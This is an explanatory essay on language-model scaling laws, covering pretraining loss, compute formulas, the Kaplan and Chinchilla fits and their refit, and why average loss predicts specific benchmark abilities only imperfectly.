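# From pretraining loss to task ability: what scaling laws for language models do and do not predict

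## Loss, benchmarks and the four steps between compute and ability

Scaling laws for language models are formulas that relate a model's error at predicting text to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found that this error falls smoothly as all three grow together, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

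The regularity concerns the prediction of text. Most people who use, sell or regulate these models care about what the models can do, such as write working code or help an attacker break into a network. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further gains in text prediction would carry over to useful language tasks, and wrote that it would be important to find out. They drew a comparison with the economy, where smooth overall growth doesn't reveal which technologies lie behind it.

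### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Kaplan and colleagues used a list of 50,257 tokens, and their training text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the long initial phase of training, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

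To measure how well this has worked, researchers take held-out text, meaning text that they kept out of the training data, and look up the probability that the model gave to each actual token. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. That average is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

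Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token and $n$ the number of tokens. Suppose the held-out text contains the four tokens "rain fell all night", and the model, working from whatever stands before each one, gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| fell | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| all | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 4.605, so the loss is 4.605 / 4 = 1.151. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{1.151} \approx 3.16$. The model did about as well on these four tokens as if it had split its probability evenly among three options each time, one of them correct. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8.

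The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, and losses from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable. Some researchers therefore report bits per byte, which is the total loss, computed with base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running a model on one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, that gives

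$$C \approx 6ND$$

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to several openly released model families. The largest model in one of them, Pythia, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

### Benchmarks and what a score measures

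A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers call these problems downstream tasks to distinguish them from predicting training text. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice and others require the model to generate an answer, and the two kinds turn the model's probabilities into a score in different ways.

A multiple-choice test can be scored from the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, without the model writing anything. If the question is what the Earth's core is mainly made of, an evaluator can show the model the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz with letters attached and check which letter gets the highest probability. Or the evaluator can show the question alone and compare the probabilities of the four words as continuations (the cloze format). *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge,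 a set of grade-school science questions, and found that the choice of format matters a good deal. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 60.2 on a public leaderboard that used the cloze format and 78.6 in Meta's own report, which used letters. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore has to specify the test procedure as well as the model.

For coding, the standard example is HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Since a model can produce different programs on different attempts, evaluators draw many samples and compute a pass rate, the share of samples that pass. Pass rates vary widely between problems. A 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance,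 respectively, of solving three sample problems in a single attempt. Evaluators also use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes.

Evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question, a practice called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples. The examples are part of the model's input and don't change its parameters. A test that gives an instruction but no examples is called zero-shot.

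### Base models and post-training

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text and has not been trained to do what a user asks. For example, *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) uses direct completion instead of requests to test its base models on coding problems, on the grounds that a base model cannot follow instructions.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to make highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. A finished product also has software around the model, often called a harness,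 that gives it tools and manages its work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, post-training as letting the model access it, and the harness as letting the model apply it.

### Four steps from compute to ability

We can now use these terms to state the assumptions behind an argument from a model's training compute to its abilities. The argument has four steps.

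1. **Compute to pretraining loss.** A given amount of training compute, sensibly spent, yields a certain average loss on held-out text.
2. **Pretraining loss to task loss.** That average corresponds to a certain loss on the task of interest. Task loss is the same calculation restricted to the correct answers to the task's questions, for example the tokens of a correct program when the model has just read the problem.
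3. **Task loss to score.** A certain probability on correct answers produces a certain accuracy or pass rate.
4. **Base model to finished system.** The score of the base model indicates what the system will do after post-training and with its harness.

The classic scaling laws predict only pretraining loss from compute, $L = f(C)$. Predicting a benchmark score also requires $\ell = g(L)$ for task loss and $s = h(\ell)$ for the score. Knowing $f$ perfectly does not determine $g$ or $h$. Even if $f$ is smooth, $g$ or $h$ can stay flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply. There may not even be a single $g$, because two models with the same pretraining loss can differ in task loss. For example, suppose a second model gives the four tokens "rain fell all night" the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Its loss is 1.151, the same as the first model's. But if the task is to supply the last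 word, the first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2.

Real models show gaps of this kind. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a small Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, through its early training. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.734 at training step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000. Over the same period, its accuracy on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary", dropped below chance before recovering. The model was tiny and the dip was temporary, so this is no reason to expect large models to lose abilities as they train, but it shows that an ability can get worse while average loss improves. A mismatch between training text and tasks can have a similar effect. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a second training stage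 in which lower final training loss accompanied worse benchmark results, and the developers suspected that the training text at that stage did not resemble the tasks.

There is also good evidence that loss and ability may be closely related when the pretraining data stay fixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted average benchmark results against loss on held-out text, and models of different sizes, with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, all fell on one curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a research method on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same perplexity have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. Researchers still have to measure the relation between loss and ability, because its shape does not follow from the scaling law for loss.

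Task loss does not fully determine a benchmark score, because a benchmark usually counts an answer as right or wrong. A model can put more probability on a correct answer and still give a wrong one. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), four cut-down versions of OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, had lower loss on question answering than the original, but none gave more answers that exactly matched the reference. Small models solve so few HumanEval problems that their scores carry almost no information, so *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measures their loss on correct solutions instead of the pass rate.

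Scaling laws for pretraining loss have no term for post-training, and developers now put far more into that stage than they did when GPT-4 was released. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model and the version after RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, which suggested that post-training added little to that sort of ability. Microsoft AI (2026) describes training its model MAI-Thinking-1 with reinforcement learning designed to keep raising scores in mathematics and coding over many thousands of training steps. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), judged that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

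### Three claims that often run together

"Scaling is predictable" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often offered as support for another.

The most modest claim is that bigger models trained with more data and compute are better on average. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) call this smooth general capability scaling: loss on a broad body of text falls predictably, and many tasks tend to improve as it falls. This is well supported, though performance on any one task can still be very irregular.

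A stronger claim is that developers can forecast a model's score on a specific benchmark before they train it. Such a forecast must specify a test procedure and a number, and it can fail even when the average loss falls as predicted. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Every model in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to almost 0, so the probability of the right answer rises from under 1% to nearly 100%. The average loss then falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a seasonal average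 is easier to predict than a particular day.

Forecasts of scores on specific benchmarks sometimes succeed. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems, and most were close. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing experiments in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only a minority of tasks followed a simple trend, so a successful forecast on one benchmark is weak evidence that a forecast will succeed on another.

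The most ambitious claim is that people can predict a new ability, one that smaller models lack or that nobody has yet thought to test. A forecaster may then have no scores to extrapolate from, and perhaps no benchmark. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some abilities can stay unknown even after training, until somebody happens to type in the right kind of request. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal perplexity on the same data have equal capabilities "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". If they are right, loss may determine what a model can do without giving anyone a way to predict it.

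A company deciding whether to pay for a larger training run may need only the modest claim that larger models reliably bring gains across many tasks. That would make the investment less risky, even if no one can list the gains. Safety planning needs forecasts of particular capabilities, which an average across tasks does not provide. OpenAI said it forecast GPT-4's coding score because some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Schaeffer and colleagues note that governments want forecasts to guide regulation and taxation, and that pretraining loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or harm to society. A regulator who treats training compute as a sign of danger depends on all four steps between compute and ability, often for an ability that no benchmark yet covers.

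## From training compute to pretraining loss

The step from training compute to pretraining loss is better supported than the other three. Most of the evidence comes from two papers, the one by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and a 2022 paper from the AI company DeepMind. In both, loss falls smoothly with scale, but their recommendations for using a fixed amount of compute are very different.

### OpenAI's power laws

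Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When one resource was scarce and the others were plentiful, the loss followed a power law, which appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes:

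$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers), and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Compute $C$ is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP. The compute formula applies when developers pick the best model size for their compute budget.

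The exponents are small, so even large increases in scale reduce the loss only modestly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, and increasing the compute tenfold multiplies it by $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$. The trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

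Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the large-scale properties of a gas without tracking its molecules. But they had no theory to derive the formulas from, and they warned that this made it hard to know when to trust the formulas.

They also knew that the formulas must fail somewhere, because a pure power law heads towards a loss of zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Their recipe for efficient training used so little data that, long before the loss neared zero, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two curves cross at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, though Kaplan and colleagues thought the crossing point could be ten times higher or lower. In 2020, $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, or roughly $9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, was far more compute than they had used to train any model. DeepMind's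 Gopher, described in a 2021 paper, used $5.76\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

### The Chinchilla formula and irreducible loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a separate term for each source of error:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

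Their published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The term with $N$ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by training it for a finite time on a finite sample of text. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training data become. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the text is. After "rain fell all", the next word might be "night", "day" or "morning", and even a perfect predictor would have to split its probability among them.

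A percentage change in total loss is a poor guide to progress because part of the loss is irreducible. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated this with a thought experiment in which someone appends a string of random tokens to every passage. This raises every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse. The distance from the irreducible loss would then be the better measure, and they suggested that even a small fall in that distance might bring a large improvement in quality. A commenter on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites some evidence for this from other kinds of generative model, where classifiers built from the models kept improving as the models' loss approached the irreducible loss.

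The value of $E$ applies only to a particular tokenizer and mixture of text. It is also an extrapolation, since no one has trained an infinitely large model, and it changes when researchers refit the same data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated it at 1.82 in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They refitted DeepMind's formula to these points and got new coefficients of $\alpha = 0.3478$, $\beta = 0.3658$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$ and $E = 1.8172$.

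We can use the refitted formula to predict the loss of Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test its analysis. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than four times as many as any model in the fit, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is $482.01 / (7\times10^{10})^{0.3478} \approx 482.01 / 5{,}915 \approx 0.0815$. The data term is $2085.43 / (1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658} \approx 2085.43 / 27{,}737 \approx 0.0752$. Adding the constant gives a predicted loss of 1.974. The same calculation works for Gopher, a larger model that DeepMind had trained on less text with about the same compute.

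| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size term | 0.0815 | 0.0503 |
| Data term | 0.0752 | 0.1321 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9739 | 1.9996 |

Gopher's data term is more than twice its size term, so DeepMind had put too much of the compute into parameters and too little into text. In Chinchilla the two terms are nearly equal. The refit predicts losses for the two models that differ by only 0.026, or about 1.3%. DeepMind's own unrounded coefficients give 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.967 for Gopher. Both fits predict a lower loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions for that loss differ by 0.053, twice the refit's gap between the two models. Scaling laws of this kind are better for ranking ways to allocate compute than for predicting an exact loss.

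### Why the two papers disagreed on model size

Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls how much the training algorithm changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it during a run, and models do best when the decline ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than those a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This skewed their estimate of how much extra data helps. Most of their models were also small, many with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw the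 trend bend slightly at larger sizes. Other researchers later resolved the discrepancy by shortening the warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, and by matching the learning rate and the amount of text per step to the size of the model. These changes lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only marginally in large ones, which showed that poor tuning of the small runs had changed the slope of the fitted trend.

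The two teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because this gave cleaner trends, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. One of Kaplan and colleagues' small models, with two layers of width 128, has about 390,000 non-embedding parameters and another 6.4 million in its token embeddings. In a large model, the embeddings are a small share of the total, so the choice hardly matters.

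DeepMind's paper estimated the best model size by three methods. Two supported the roughly 20 training tokens per parameter that Chinchilla received, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the formula was sound but had been fitted incorrectly. DeepMind's program had averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best coefficients. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this cause. The early stop also produced a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

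The refit makes the three methods' results consistent. For a fixed compute $C = 6ND$, loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. At that point, a small percentage increase in parameters reduces loss as much as the same percentage increase in data. With the refitted coefficients and Chinchilla's compute, this gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the Chinchilla paper's advice holds up despite doubts about its fits.

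### What the two papers found about tasks

When Kaplan and colleagues write that "performance" improves with scale, they mean loss. They came closest to testing transfer when they measured their models' loss on text from other sources, including Wikipedia, two collections of books and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. Loss on each of these fell along with loss on the kind of text the models were trained on, differing from it by a small and nearly constant amount. The loss on other sources depended almost entirely on how well the model predicted the kind of text it was trained on, regardless of how long training had lasted or how close it was to finished.

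This is good evidence that the improvement in loss extends beyond the test set. But the other sources were also mostly ordinary prose, and every model had trained on the same data. Kaplan and colleagues reported no benchmark scores alongside these losses.

Hoffmann and colleagues did test tasks, by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher on a long list of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Chinchilla | Gopher |
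|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (5 examples) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension (few-shot) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions, factual recall (5 examples) | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (zero-shot) | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| LAMBADA, final word of a passage (zero-shot) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
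| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning (zero-shot) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that Chinchilla "uniformly and significantly outperforms" Gopher. "Uniformly" is a little strong, because Chinchilla did worse on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, and the two models tied on PIQA. Still, Chinchilla's advantage is broad, and it is only a quarter of Gopher's size. They also suggested that better modelling of the training text may by itself bring large gains on TruthfulQA.

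The comparison did test a prediction about loss. Kaplan and colleagues had a formula that combined size and data:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

With their fitted constants, it gives a loss of 1.69 for Chinchilla and 1.63 for Gopher. They designed it for models trained until the loss stops falling and used a different tokenizer, so these values can't be compared with DeepMind's. The order can be, and it favors Gopher, whereas DeepMind predicted a lower loss for Chinchilla. Chinchilla then beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, although Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included some of the test text.

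The formula does not predict that Chinchilla would score 67.6% on MMLU, or that reading comprehension would improve by ten points and physical reasoning by none. DeepMind found these results by training both models and giving them the same tests. The only MMLU forecast in the paper came from 73 human forecasters, who predicted in 2021 that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

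The comparison also doesn't show that every gain came from the better balance of size and data, because DeepMind changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), stored the parameters more precisely, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. Its tests showed that the new optimizer lowered the loss and improved later task performance. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. Two runs can show which model is better, but they are too few to show the shape of a curve relating loss to scores.

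Toxicity hardly changed with loss. DeepMind generated 25,000 samples from each model and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The average scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. Because the two models used equal training compute, a rule based on compute alone would make the same prediction for both.

### What makes loss predictable

Pretraining loss can be measured precisely partly because the test sample is large. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 and the tokens were independent, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.0001. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error is larger, but it is still tiny compared with the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between training runs that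 differed only in their random starting point. Scores on a benchmark with a few hundred questions are far less precise.

Loss also responds to every small change in probability. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%, its loss on that word falls by 0.69, even though it would still almost never produce the word. Because loss is averaged over many kinds of text, its curve stays smooth even when the model improves suddenly on a few of them.

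The remaining condition is that the small and large runs share a fixed recipe, with the same data, architecture and tuning method. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post based on experience training models, argues that clear laws hold only when the data distribution stays fixed and the loss is measured on that same corpus. Under such conditions, small runs can predict the loss of much larger ones. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, extrapolated loss to runs that needed over 300 times the compute used for the fit, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models.

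### Where the laws bend

The scaling law can change with the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and still found that parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Data quality matters more, since Besiroglu and colleagues report that the developers of the DeepSeek models found the optimal number of tokens per parameter to be lower for cleaner text. Which of two models has the lower loss can also depend on the kind of text they are tested on. Chinchilla had lower loss than Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from another company, on all parts of the Pile except mathematics problems and technical chat logs.

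Repeated data cause a different problem, because the formula counts every token the same way, whether or not the model has already seen the text. DeepMind fitted it to runs that used less than one full pass of the data. Bryant and Liu argue in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) that the laws now guiding model training describe only this data-rich regime. A second pass over the same text still helps, but each further pass helps less, so a developer who repeats scarce text and counts it as new will predict too low a loss.

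Scaling laws are also tricky to fit in practice. Weng (2026) considers them one of the most important empirical findings in deep learning, but gives this problem its own section in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 provided the code. It also found that changes to the fitting procedure can reverse a paper's conclusions.

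Some errors come from widely used methods. One of DeepMind's three approaches trains models of several sizes with the same compute, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the parabola gives a biased answer even on artificial data with no noise. The practical effect appears modest. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the bias led to a model that was somewhat too small, equivalent to wasting 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

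Extrapolation makes all of these errors larger. DeepMind noticed that straight lines fitted to its smallest, middle and largest runs gave different optimal models. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a separate collection of training runs. The formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the data used for the fit, but its error was three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's own new formula was more accurate within the range, but its error grew more than fivefold over the same distance. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction for a much larger one will be accurate.

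*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* collects the losses of 485 published models and fits more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. It concludes that an error of about 4% is roughly the best achievable when predicting a large model's loss, according to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. For Chinchilla, 4% of the predicted loss is 0.08, which is three times the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher and about half of all the loss that any amount of further scaling could remove.

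## From average loss to loss on a particular task

Suppose a developer has correctly predicted a model's pretraining loss and now wants to know its loss on one task, such as completing Python programs. Pretraining loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens are unrelated to Python.

### Why an average can hide a skill

If we group the tokens by the skill a model needs to predict them, the average loss is a weighted sum:

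$$L = \sum_k f_k L_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of tokens that depend on skill $k$, and $L_k$ is the model's average loss on those tokens. Ganguli and colleagues used similar arithmetic for a skill that goes from absent to almost perfect, but a partial improvement is even harder to see in the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 5% ($e^{-3}$) to about 61% ($e^{-0.5}$), which could turn a useless model into a fairly reliable one. But the average loss over all tokens falls by only 2.5 / 10,000 = 0.00025.

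An improvement on one task's tokens might lower the average loss by only 0.00025. The random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' training runs, about 0.02, is about 80 times as large, and the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, 0.026, is about a hundred times as large. If the loss on all the other tokens rose by 0.00025, the average would not change.

A low average doesn't guarantee much about a rare skill either. Each group of tokens has its own irreducible loss, $E_k$, which no model can beat on average. The gaps between the losses and these minimums add up to the gap between the average loss and the irreducible loss $E$, which means that no single gap can be too large:

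$$L_k - E_k \le \frac{L - E}{f_k}$$

The refitted Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's average loss about 0.157 above its irreducible loss. If a skill governs a fifth of all tokens, the loss on those tokens can be at most about 0.78 above its irreducible level, which is a useful limit. For a skill that governs one token in 10,000, the limit is about 1,570, which is too high to be useful because a model that guesses evenly among 50,257 tokens has a loss of only 10.8.

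Individual tokens do behave very differently from the average in real training runs. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tracked the perplexity of single tokens across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The average fell steadily, but the perplexity of many tokens, mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, levelled off early. Other tokens became harder for a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict as training went on. In larger models, the perplexity of those tokens first rose and then fell.

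Some of the improvement in loss also comes from abilities with no obvious use. Xia and colleagues replaced every token in some texts with a random one, and larger models still predicted the resulting text better than smaller ones did. This is probably because larger models adapt better to the preceding text, even when it is noise.

### Theories that connect loss to skills

Researchers have tried to prove that lower loss must help with tasks, but each proof needs an assumption about how the tasks relate to the text. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, studied text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They noticed that this can be turned into sentence completion by adding "This movie is" to the end of the review and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next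 word. More generally, we can give each word in the vocabulary a weight, multiply it by the word's probability of coming next, add the results, and classify the text by the sign of the total.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if this method works well with the true next-word probabilities. More exactly, a task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in absolute value, achieves a classification loss of at most $\tau$. They prove that a language model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can solve such tasks with an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

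The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If a model's expected loss in some context is $\delta$ above the minimum, its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, added up over the whole vocabulary. With weights no larger than $B$, this can shift the total by at most $B\sqrt{2\delta}$. If the task's texts resemble the pretraining text, averaging over them gives

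$$\text{task loss} \le \tau + B\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

This is a weak guarantee at realistic losses. With Chinchilla's 0.157 and $B = 1$, the second term is 0.56. But $B$ usually has to be larger, because words like "good" and "boring" receive only part of the probability. If their combined probability is 10%, the weights must be at least 10 for the total to reach 1, where the hinge loss, a common measure of classification loss, can fall to zero. The second term then becomes 5.6, well above the hinge loss of 1 for a classifier that always outputs zero. Halving the term requires a fourfold cut in $\varepsilon$, which would take roughly 2,400 times the compute under the refitted Chinchilla formula. The theorem helps explain why better text prediction is useful, but it can't be used to forecast a score.

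In their 2023 paper *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal treat each passage of text as a product of several skills drawn at random from a long list, and they measure understanding with multiple-choice questions about the passage. They assume that a model's error rate on these questions tracks the gap between its loss and the minimum. Because the skills are mixed at random, most of them must then have an error rate not far above the average. The theory also covers combinations of skills. If the gap halves, the model becomes as good with pairs of skills as it was with single ones. But some skills may be exceptions, and the theory can't identify them in advance, so it can't rule out that a particular dangerous ability is one of them.

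Eric Michaud and colleagues explained in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, also from 2023, how a smooth loss curve could arise from abrupt learning. They assume that skills come in discrete units that a model either has or lacks, that models learn the most useful units first, and that the frequency with which text calls on each unit follows a power law. We can see how this works by supposing that the $k$-th most common skill governs a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by 2.5 at a stroke:

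| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is still missing | Loss above the minimum | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 0.591 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.191 | 0.00094 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.061 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.019 | 0.000001 |

Each time the number of skills grows tenfold, the remaining loss shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, so the loss follows a smooth power law. The model learns each skill in a single jump, but after the first few dozen, the jumps are too small to see on the curve.

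In this model, average loss still predicts rare skills very well, because every model learns skills in the same order. A loss of 0.191 above the minimum means that the model has the first 100 skills and lacks the rest. A forecaster can therefore use the average loss to infer whether a model has a skill, even if the skill's effect on that average can't be detected, provided that other models have already shown where the skill falls in the order. The order depends on how often each skill is useful in the training text, so a different mix of text would give a different order. Real text is more complicated, since predicting one word can take several skills at once.

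### Models with the same loss and the same training data

The OPT models, which Meta trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, fit the idea of a common order quite well. Xia and colleagues tested checkpoints from models of six sizes on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two solved examples in each prompt. Small and large models with the same perplexity on held-out text had about the same average accuracy and made similar token-by-token predictions. Xia and colleagues concluded that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order.

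Training compute predicted scores less well in the same experiment. At equal compute, the smaller OPT models consistently scored higher than the larger ones, except for the very smallest models.

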